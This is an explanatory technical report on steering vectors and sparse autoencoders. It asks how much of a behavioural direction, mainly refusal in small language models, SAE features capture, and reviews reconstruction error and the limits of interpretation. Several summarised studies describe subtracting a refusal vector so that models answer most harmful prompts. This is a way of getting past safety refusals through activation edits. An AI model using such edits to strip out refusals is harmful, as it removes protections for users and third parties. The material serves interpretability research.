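# Steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features: what each captures of a behavioural direction

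## Background: activations, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it runs. A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to the activations to change the model's output, for example to make it sound angrier, agree more readily or refuse. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and people can name many of those entries. Researchers can use an SAE to list the dictionary entries that a steering vector contains and infer the behaviour from them, though how much of the behaviour such a list explains is harder to determine than it looks.

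In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied how Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answers questions about recent events. The model sometimes invents a fact and sometimes declines to answer. Its refusals nearly always open with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff that begins "As of". Kazei trained a linear classifier to predict, from the model's state just before the first word of the answer, whether it would invent or decline, and then used the classifier's direction as a steering vector. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, adding this vector at 0.9 times the length of the state raised the share of answers with a refusal opening from 10% to 97%. Kazei also used an SAE to identify features associated with this direction: hedging, officialese, politeness, apology, and feature 2191, which corresponds to the opening word "As" in English and Chinese.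 Adding feature 2191 alone, at about half the strength, made a refusal opening the most probable next word on all 30 questions.

The same experiments give reasons to be cautious about saying that the model refuses because of feature 2191. Only about a third of the forced openings led to actual refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. The feature's direction and the steering vector both produce the opening, even though they are between 75 and 81 degrees apart, depending on the version of the vector. The SAE also accounted for only about half of the variance in the model's states, so its features missed much of what the model was working with.

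### The residual stream and its directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token position it keeps one long vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for each possible next token.

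In this report, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position for a given input. In Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, an activation is a list of 2,048 numbers, or a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector whose length is ignored. The usual measure of how closely two directions align is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the 0.16 to 0.25 that Kazei found between feature 2191 and the steering vector is well above chance, even though the two directions are far from aligned.

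Both tools rest on the idea that some directions have meaning, so that moving the model's state along one of them makes it express more anger, doubt or French. Lieberum and colleagues cite several lines of evidence that a significant share of activations are sums of a few such vectors. But they point out that nothing shows which vectors are the meaningful ones.

### Activation addition and the mean difference

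The intervention itself is one line of arithmetic. At a chosen layer, the activation h becomes

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength of the push. The model then computes the remaining layers as usual. Nothing in its weights changes.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called this activation addition in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, and built v from a single pair of prompts. They ran the model on "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens, and subtracted the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient, added it to the activations of another prompt at the same layer, and let the model continue the text. With this vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters,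 a vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. The method needs no optimisation and no data beyond the two prompts.

A single pair is also its weakness, since two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that single-pair vectors do not work consistently across behaviours and depend on the prompt, and they replaced the single difference with an average over hundreds of pairs:

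v = (1/N) Σ [a(qᵢ, answer with the behaviour) − a(qᵢ, opposite answer)]

Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question qᵢ written out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. The term a( ) is the activation at that letter. Subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, and averaging over pairs tends to remove the effects of particular questions. Panickssery and colleagues did this for seven behaviours, including refusal, and added the resulting vector at every token position after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the refusing answer on test questions was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. But for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), adding the vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic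 answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

This average is called the mean difference, and it equals the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not. Pairing the prompts is convenient but not necessary, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, for instance, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 unpaired harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean difference is the most common way to make a steering vector, but there are others. Kazei derived his from a classifier, and in a further experiment he searched directly for the vector that most raised the probability of a refusal opening.

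The strength α is hard to interpret on its own because activations differ in length from model to model. Joad and colleagues scaled their vectors to length one, then used an α of 100 in Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 in Llama 3 8B. Kazei reports strength as a fraction of the activation's length, which is more informative. Adding a long enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so careful experiments also test random vectors of the same length, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) does. In Kazei's tests, three random directions did not change the model's answers when the added vector was shorter than the activation. Beyond that length, one of them disrupted some refusals simply because the vector was so large.

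### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE has two halves. For an activation x with n numbers, the encoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder computes a rebuilt activation from the result:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are matrices and b_enc and b_dec are fixed vectors, all learned in training, and σ is a simple function that sets small or negative values to zero. The list f(x) has M entries, where M is much larger than n. The SAE in Kazei's study, for example, has 32,768 entries for activations of 2,048 numbers. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the residual stream. The decoder multiplies each column by the matching entry of f(x) and adds the results. A feature is one entry together with its column. The entry is the feature's strength, which the encoder computes for each activation, and the column is its direction, which stays the same. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall,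 Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for what is called a feature here, and keeps "feature" for the concepts that the model itself supposedly represents. The distinction is fair, because an SAE can learn entries that match none of the model's concepts.

Researchers want such a dictionary because of superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*). If this is right, none of the 2,048 numbers stands for one particular concept, and a larger dictionary is needed to separate the concepts.

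Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty on f(x))

The squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction favours accuracy, the penalty favours using few features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because there are more directions than dimensions, so infinitely many combinations sum to the same activation, and a sum of ten thousand entries would fit very well but explain nothing. Early SAEs penalised the total strength of the features (the L1 penalty). The SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues and of He and colleagues penalise the number of nonzero features (the L0 penalty), and their σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. A third design, TopK, needs no such penalty because it keeps only the K largest values, 50 in Kazei's case.

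The function σ also keeps strengths from falling below zero, so zero means that a concept is absent and a positive value indicates how strongly it is present. If strengths could be negative, a single direction would have to represent one concept at positive strengths and another at negative strengths, and there is no reason to expect the two to form a natural pair.

An activation x is exactly the sum of the decoder's reconstruction, x̂, and the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The error is the part of the activation that no feature describes, and it can be large.

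SAEs and steering vectors are made very differently. Panickssery and colleagues could make a steering vector in under five minutes on one GPU, using examples of the single behaviour they were studying. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of general text, without targeting any behaviour, and the whole collection took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. An SAE's dictionary therefore reflects what varies in ordinary text, and whether it has good entries for refusal is partly luck.

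### How good is an SAE?

One of the three standard measures of an SAE is the average number of active features per activation, often written L0. The SAEs that He and colleagues trained had L0 targets of 80 and 160, and those of McDougall and colleagues range from 10 to 150.

Variance explained compares the rebuilt activations with the crudest possible guess, which is to answer with the average activation x̄ every time:

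variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. Kazei's figure of about one half is on this scale.

For the last measure, researchers replace the real activation with the rebuilt one, let the model run on, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reports this for a GPT-2 XL SAE with 131,072 features, of which about 60 were active at a time. The substitution raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, this means the probability the model gave the correct next token on a typical guess fell from about 5.6% to 4.7%. The researchers also expressed the result as 97.5% of the loss "recovered", which sounds better because it is measured against the damage from replacing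 the activation with zeros, which pushes the loss above 10. They did not think the SAE was particularly good, as most of its features were never active.

Two SAEs can explain about the same share of variance but affect the model's loss differently. When He and colleagues allowed more active features, the variance explained hardly changed, but the model's predictions moved closer to normal. In the SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues, the unexplained variance was roughly the same wherever in the layer they placed the SAE, but the model's predictions suffered most when it was in the residual stream. The effect on the model evidently depends on which directions the missing variance lies in, and Lieberum and colleagues note that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. All three measures are also averages over general text, so an SAE could do well on each of them and still represent a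 rare behaviour poorly.

### Sufficient, necessary, complete

Saying that certain features are "why" a model refuses can mean at least three things. A set of features is causally sufficient for an effect if adding those features alone reproduces it. The set is causally necessary for a behaviour if removing the features stops the behaviour. It is complete for a behaviour if nothing outside the set can produce it.

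In the evening, a desk lamp can light a dark room by itself, so it is sufficient. If a ceiling light is also on, the room stays bright when someone unplugs the lamp, so the lamp is not necessary. With both off, the room is dark, so the pair is necessary in the evening. The pair is still not complete, because in the morning the window lights the room without either of them. A test of necessity holds only for the conditions in which it was run, and for a language model those conditions are the prompts.

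Kazei's experiment shows that feature 2191 is sufficient to start a refusal but not to complete one. He also pushed refusing answers backwards along the same direction, and most of them turned into invented facts. This suggests that the feature may also be necessary, but a hard push does more than remove the feature's existing contribution. Joad and colleagues test necessity more directly. They encode the activation, set the chosen features to zero, decode, and let the model continue from the result. This still removes slightly more than the chosen features, because the decoded activation also lacks the reconstruction error.

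Completeness is the hardest of the three to show. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) calls one direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", but even if that claim is wholly correct, some other direction could also produce refusals. He et al., using their own SAE on Qwen3-1.7B, found a feature at layer 18 that raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 42% to 67%. Both the layer and the kind of refusal differ from Kazei's, and the layer 18 feature may well act through later ones like 2191, but neither experiment rules out other routes to refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) tested completeness directly, using parts of the network instead of SAE features. Selected sets, averaging about a third of the parts, reproduced 88% to 101% of the steering effect. The remaining parts, used alone,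 had almost no effect in two models but still steered weakly in others, even though the selected parts had been enough.

A feature is interpretable if a person can say what it stands for. This is another separate property, and an interpretable feature may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Kazei's apology feature is active on 97% of refusals and has an obvious meaning, yet steering along it never made the model open with an apology. Google DeepMind's researchers listed the features active on a sentence about weddings, kept the ones they could interpret, and got a much worse steering vector than the original. Some of what they had lost was in features of the sentence they were subtracting, and they could not explain why those features mattered so much.

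## What a difference between activations contains

A mean difference needs no dictionary, and nothing restricts it to directions that someone chose in advance. If m₊ and m₋ are the average activations with and without the behaviour, then

v = m₊ − m₋

and adding v to m₋ gives back m₊ exactly. Whatever separates the two averages at that layer is in v, however hard it may be to interpret. An SAE gives no such guarantee, because its rebuilt activations lack the reconstruction error.

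But subtraction does not sort what it keeps. One can write any activation as a sum of four terms:

activation = offset + behaviour + correlates + remainder

The offset is common to all activations at that layer. The behaviour term is what the researcher is after. Correlates are other properties that happen to be more frequent in one set of prompts than in the other, such as topic, length or the letter a prompt ends in. The remainder is whatever else is particular to that prompt. Averaging and subtracting cancels the offset and shrinks the remainder, which leaves

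v = difference in behaviour + difference in correlates + sampling noise

### Answer letters, topics and noise

Panickssery and colleagues use multiple-choice questions and take the model's activation at the letter of an answer. If A always stood for the answer that shows the behaviour, v would largely be the direction from B to A. To prevent this, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised the letters, and did the same with "Yes" and "No". Their vectors still moved the model further when the desired answer had a particular letter or word, and the favoured letter varied by behaviour. Balancing the letters removes them from the average, but the model can still respond more strongly to the vector when the desired answer has one letter rather than the other.

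Labels can also affect the difference in a less obvious way. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. If the model's mistakes fall mostly on one of these two labels, the average activation over its correct answers minus the average over its wrong ones is mostly the difference between the labels. A vector meant to improve reasoning then just makes one label more likely.

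*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested the effect of topic in a controlled comparison, building vectors for ten concepts from two datasets of equal size. One had a natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. With a variant of the mean difference that subtracts the average over all the data, the steering score fell from 0.565 on the mixed dataset to 0.306 on the skewed one. The skewed vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's own direction, so it was mostly a topic vector. Removing that direction raised the score to 0.583.

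The vector also depends a good deal on where in the text the researcher reads the activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied the source of the activations, in three models and for targets ranging from emoji-heavy style to refusal. Steering succeeded in 48% of cases on average when they used the activation at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, and in 20% when they averaged over the tokens of an answer that already showed it. They propose that the useful signal is at the point where the model is about to produce the behaviour. The activation there also reflects the chat formatting, the user's question and the general task of continuing a text, and these enter the vector too unless the other set of prompts shares them.

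Sampling noise is easier to quantify. For prompts drawn independently, the expected squared length of the noise in v is

(Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋) / N

where Tr Σ is the variance within a set, summed over all coordinates, and N is the number of prompts in each set. Pairing the prompts usually reduces the noise, because much of the remainder is the same in both members of a pair. In a master's thesis on Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors made from random subsets of pairs with a vector made from 500 pairs. For most of 36 behaviours, 100 pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.9 and 150 gave one above 0.95. (The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which flatters the agreement slightly.) Small samples do much worse. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language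 Models*, found that vectors made from 5 to 30 pairs varied so much that differences between types of prompt disappeared in the noise. Joad and colleagues' 32 prompts on each side are close to that range, although a behaviour that separates the two sets cleanly needs fewer.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, turned the same quantities into a diagnostic:

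signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the vector steered. To investigate why, the study simulated activations with a known true direction. The ratio closely tracked the cosine similarity between the mean difference and that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). But the two simulated sets differed only along the true direction, so only sampling noise could make the mean difference deviate from it. In real data, a topic that separated the sets cleanly would also raise the ratio. A high ratio is therefore evidence that v is a well-measured difference between the sets, but that difference may not be in the intended behaviour.

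### What the subtraction removes

Activations share a large offset from zero, so the average activation on angry texts, for example, partly reflects something unrelated to anger. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) subtracted this offset and got better steering than without the subtraction, though not at every layer of GPT-J. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) gives the reason that the offset encodes nothing about the task and only dilutes the vector. Taking the difference between two means removes the offset automatically.

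Subtracting the activations also removes everything else the two sets share, some of which may matter for the behaviour. For example, harmful and harmless prompts are both requests to an assistant. If refusal depends on the model representing the prompt as a request, the subtraction cancels that representation, and the vector works only when the new prompt produces it again.

Averaging also removes variation between prompts. Suppose that showing a behaviour shifts the activation by w + u on half of the prompts and by w − u on the other half. The average shift is w, even if u is much longer than w. Real behaviours can vary in this way. *Curveball Steering* (2026) used a non-linear method to compute a separate shift for each prompt for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The shifts fell into clusters at different angles to the mean difference, so any single vector was a compromise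 between them.

The mean difference v is also not always the direction that best separates the two sets. Braun's thesis illustrates a case in which the two sets of activations overlap heavily along v, although another direction separates them fairly well. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, looks for such a direction by computing Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance within the sets. Unlike the mean difference, this gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each set.

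The vector therefore contains the whole average difference, but only for one layer, one choice of token positions and one collection of prompts. It is not a full account of the behaviour, because a constant shift may describe what the model does poorly, and part of the vector may be unrelated to the behaviour.

### Steering one prompt at a time

The effect of a steering vector varies widely between inputs, and this variation is not visible in averages. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each input, they increased the vector's strength and measured the slope of the desired answer's score relative to the undesired answer's. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat had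 the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all samples, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

The best explanation so far is the compromise described above. Braun and colleagues compared each pair's difference with the average across all pairs, which is the steering vector. When the individual differences pointed in roughly the same direction, the vector had a larger effect and fewer answers moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, many of the individual differences were nearly perpendicular to their average.

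A vector can also weaken when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues made vectors under one set of instructions and applied them under another, such as a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, and they transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it would not otherwise do.

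These two studies used models from 2023 and early 2024. Bhattarai and Alhanai used Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and in all of them the success of steering still depended on how cleanly the data separated the two sets. All three groups scored multiple-choice answers, which is an easier test than free text. Using a fixed steering strength, α, also makes results uneven. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one value was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

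### Three refusal vectors, one set of connections

Refusal is one of the behaviours that steering vectors control well, and researchers have traced a vector's effect on it in more detail than for any other behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For each model, they computed a vector by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless prompts from the mean on 128 harmful ones. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations raised the share of harmful test prompts that the models answered from at most 4% to between 80% and 85%, and adding it made them refuse at least 97% of harmless ones.

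For Gemma and Llama, they also trained two vectors at the same layer. One makes the model assign high probability to texts that show the desired behaviour (next-token prediction), and the other makes a desired response more probable relative to an undesired one (preference optimisation). All three vectors worked about equally well, but their pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42.

Cheng and colleagues then asked which connections inside the model transmit the effect. A connection here runs from the output of one attention or feed-forward block to the input of a later one. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the words on which the steered and unsteered models disagreed. Then they steered the model again while holding every connection outside a chosen set at its unsteered value, and computed

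faithfulness = (m(chosen set) − m(no steering)) / (m(full steering) − m(no steering))

where m is the score of the steered model's next word minus the score of the unsteered model's. With the mean difference, about 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough for a faithfulness of 85%. The remaining connections without the chosen ones recovered almost nothing.

The three kinds of vector used nearly the same connections. Roughly 90% or more of a smaller set found with one vector was also in a larger set found with another. Connections found with the mean difference also transmitted most of the effect of the trained vectors, and vice versa, while random sets of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

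The agreement is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the three vectors are not independent. Cheng and colleagues steered with the mean difference to produce the examples of the model complying with harmful requests that they needed to train the other two. This may explain some of the similarity.

An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and, separately, what to copy from it. In the same study, freezing the attention weights at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.83% on average, whereas freezing what the heads copy reduced it by 64%. So the vector works mainly by changing the content that heads pass on. In Gemma, the words closest to the next-token vector were junk such as "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After that vector had passed through individual heads, the nearest words included "forbidding", "prohibition" and "never".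 The researchers picked these words from each head's top 20, but the examples still show that a vector can look meaningless where it is added and have an intelligible effect a layer or two later.

Finally, they set parts of the vectors to zero. They ranked the coordinates by how strongly a small change in each affected the next word, and removed the least influential. Most of the effect remained after they removed about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In Llama, a mean difference with only 9 of its 3,072 coordinates left lost about 5% of its success on a separate set of harmful prompts. Even removing coordinates at random did little damage up to about 40%. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusal signal is spread redundantly over many coordinates. But it may only mean that 60% of the vector's strength was enough, because deleting a random 40%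 of the coordinates leaves, on average, the same vector at 60% of its strength plus some noise.

These are raw coordinates, the individual numbers in the activation, not SAE features. A feature's direction generally involves all 3,072 coordinates, so a vector equal to a single feature could have no zeros, while one with nine nonzero coordinates could take hundreds of features to write out. This result therefore can't be used to estimate how many features refusal needs. It also covers only refusal, which Cheng and colleagues chose partly because it steers so well, and they warn that some of their findings may not hold for other concepts.

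### Can behaviour single out one vector?

If several different vectors produce the same refusals, the refusals cannot reveal which of them is the model's own representation of refusing. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is true of steering in general. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If there is a direction n for which Jn = 0, then

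J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n steers exactly as v does. So does v plus any multiple of n, which makes infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but it does not show that such an n exists. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and far fewer columns, so its shape does not force it to send any direction to zero. J also changes with the prompt, and it would have to send the same n to zero for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 86% to 94% of the activation space is inert. They base this on how little activations varied in those directions over 200 prompts, but a model's output might still change sharply when someone pushes its activations in a direction where they normally vary little. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are also the ones with little effect on the output.

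Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support a weaker claim, that adding a perpendicular vector changes the model's outputs but usually has little effect on the measured trait. They computed mean-difference steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and added a random perpendicular vector to each. Trait scores, which were assigned by classifiers, changed by an average of about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by convention. But when the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the model's next-word scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. In one test with ordinary prompts, the difference in trait scores reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but it is well above their own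 threshold of 0.2.

Better evidence comes from vectors that differ but have been shown to work, such as the three refusal vectors of Cheng and colleagues. In another case, Braun and colleagues made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The vectors had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no prompt type produced clearly better steering than the rest. This fits badly with the large differences that Ye and colleagues found between sources, though Braun and colleagues always read the activation at or just before a one-token answer, while Ye and colleagues also averaged over whole texts.

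Vectors with low cosine similarity can still work for the same reason. If two vectors each have a cosine similarity of r with a common direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity with each other is r². Cheng and colleagues measured similarities from 0.10 to 0.42, which correspond to r values from 0.32 to 0.65. Their vectors could therefore share the component that produces the steering effect and differ only in components that have little effect on later layers. The shared connections suggest this, as does the overlap between the coordinates that survived removal in each vector, which was well above chance. All three vectors may contain a single refusal direction, but steering with any one of them would not isolate it.

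A steering vector can therefore be sufficient for an effect without being minimal or unique. This makes it harder to interpret a decomposition of the vector into SAE features and an error term. The features may reflect the topic of the prompts or components that have no effect on later layers, and an equally effective vector could decompose into different features. The size of the error term is also hard to interpret, because a small part of the vector may produce most of the effect and a large part may produce none of it.

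## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Any part of a steering vector that lies outside an SAE's features comes from the SAE's reconstruction errors on the prompts used to compute the vector. The training loss itself causes some of this error, so even unlimited training would not remove all of it.

### Why training produces an error

Suppose an activation has a component of strength a along some direction, perpendicular to everything else in it. Leaving the component out adds a² to the squared error. Representing it with a feature removes the a² but adds λ to the loss, since λ is the price of one more active feature under an L0 penalty. The feature lowers the loss only if

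a² > λ

so a component weaker than √λ stays in the error even when the dictionary has a perfect entry for it. A TopK SAE has no λ, but it loses whatever is not among the K strongest features.

Rare concepts are at a further disadvantage because the number of entries is limited. An entry for a concept that occurs on a fraction p of tokens lowers the average loss by roughly

p(a² − λ)

Training tends to favour weak but common concepts over strong but rare ones, because it minimises the average loss. A concept that reduces the loss by 100 units on one token in 100,000 reduces the average by 0.001, while one that reduces it by 1 unit on one token in 100 reduces the average by 0.01. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, repeat an example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features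 for only about 60% of them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200, some of which occurred up to 20,000 times as often as others. They trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 entries and the correct number of active features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them but the other three still recovered almost none, so rarity was not the only obstacle.

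A sparse autoencoder can leave out a dense component even when it is strong. If the component's squared strength a² is divided evenly among k perpendicular directions, a feature for any one of them reduces the error by only a²/k. When that is less than the sparsity penalty λ, the autoencoder leaves out all k directions, and the error includes the full a². This happens only if the k strengths vary independently, because a fixed pattern across many directions is a single direction, which one feature can represent.

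An L1 penalty also weakens the features that stay active. If the true strength is a and the feature's strength is f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Every active feature is therefore too weak by λ/2, which is called shrinkage. In a toy model, Bal (2026) re-estimated the strengths without changing which features were active (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*). The strengths rose by 22.5% in an L1 SAE and hardly changed in a TopK SAE. L0 penalties also avoid shrinkage, because the penalty for an active feature does not depend on its strength.

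### How large the error is

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a variance explained of 0.75 for a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raises the model's loss from 2.94 to 3.05. The reconstruction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the activation and is 92% as long, so the error is about 40% as long as the activation. This is a large error for an SAE with a "loss recovered" score of 99%.

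The shorter reconstructions are more likely due to omission than to shrinkage. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, also found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. Leaving something out of a vector shortens it too. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, the ratio of the reconstruction's length to the activation's equals their cosine similarity, as it does in Neuronpedia's figures. O'Neill and colleagues measured shrinkage separately and found almost none in Gemma Scope.

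SAEs with more active features explain more of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 active features, which explained 85% and 89% of the variance at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and 81% at a layer of Llama 3 8B. Kazei's SAE, with 50 active features, explained about half. Reconstruction quality also varies with depth. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that reconstructions of the residual stream preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in the next three, and then gradually better towards the end.

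A modest increase in loss can mean a large drop in ability, because language models improve slowly with scale. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test in which researchers substituted the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4. The resulting loss was about what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

A small increase, on the other hand, is weak evidence about any one rare behaviour. Suppose one token in 10,000 of ordinary text depends on the model's representation of refusal, and the SAE omits this representation entirely, which raises the loss on those tokens by 5. The probability of the correct token there falls by a factor of about 150, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005, less than a two-hundredth of the increase that Neuronpedia lists. Researchers therefore have to measure the error on prompts that show the behaviour.

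### What is in the error

Engels and colleagues found that much of the error is systematic, so averaging over many prompts may not remove it from a mean difference as it would remove most unstructured noise. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map that predicts each coordinate of the error as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. They fitted it on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000, where it predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar map predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

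Missing features would produce this kind of error. If the dictionary has no entry for some direction, the activation's component along that direction goes into the error, and a weighted sum of the activation's entries can give its size. The map's predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so the map was not just undoing a general shortening of them.

This matters for steering vectors because linear maps commute with averages. If the error is approximately Bx + c, where B is a matrix and c a constant vector, then

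average error with the behaviour − average error without it ≈ B(m₊ − m₋) = Bv

Adding more prompts does not shrink this term, as long as the map fits those prompts. A direction missing from the dictionary therefore reappears in the error part of the steering vector, at the same strength it had in the mean difference.

The nonlinear part of the error, which no linear map predicts, stayed about the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but they suggest that the nonlinear part holds fewer features that the original SAE failed to learn. Both parts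 still damaged the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to their size.

To test whether the encoder picks the wrong features, Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for the best combination of the same number of features from the same dictionary. Unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part of the error barely changed. Sparsity itself may better explain the nonlinear part. With a fixed cutoff, a weak component goes entirely into the error and a strong one hardly at all, so the error isn't a linear function of the component's strength. This explanation also fits their observation that the nonlinear part shrinks when more features are active.

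A comment on the LessWrong post *what is the functional role of sae errors* suggests that the nonlinear half consists of mistakes introduced by the SAE, not meaningful features of the model. The experiments don't establish this, but if the SAE wrongly adds something to the reconstruction, the error contains the same thing with the opposite sign. Part of an error term may therefore only correct the features and carry no information about the behaviour.

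A larger dictionary would help with some of this, because it has room for directions that were missing. The linear part of the error did shrink as SAEs grew. But when Engels and colleagues extrapolated the trend, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain even in very large SAEs. They also found that larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If a small SAE reconstructs refusals poorly, a larger one of the same kind probably will too.

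O'Neill and colleagues changed the training text rather than the size of the SAE. They trained SAEs on 195,000 medical questions with their answers, about 50 million tokens, at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of comparable size, and less of their error was linearly predictable. The dictionary evidently had enough entries for medical concepts when it didn't have to cover other subjects too. But by their measure, the nonlinear part of the error was a larger share of the variance than with Gemma Scope. Specialising an SAE seems to recover missing features without addressing the cause of the remaining error.

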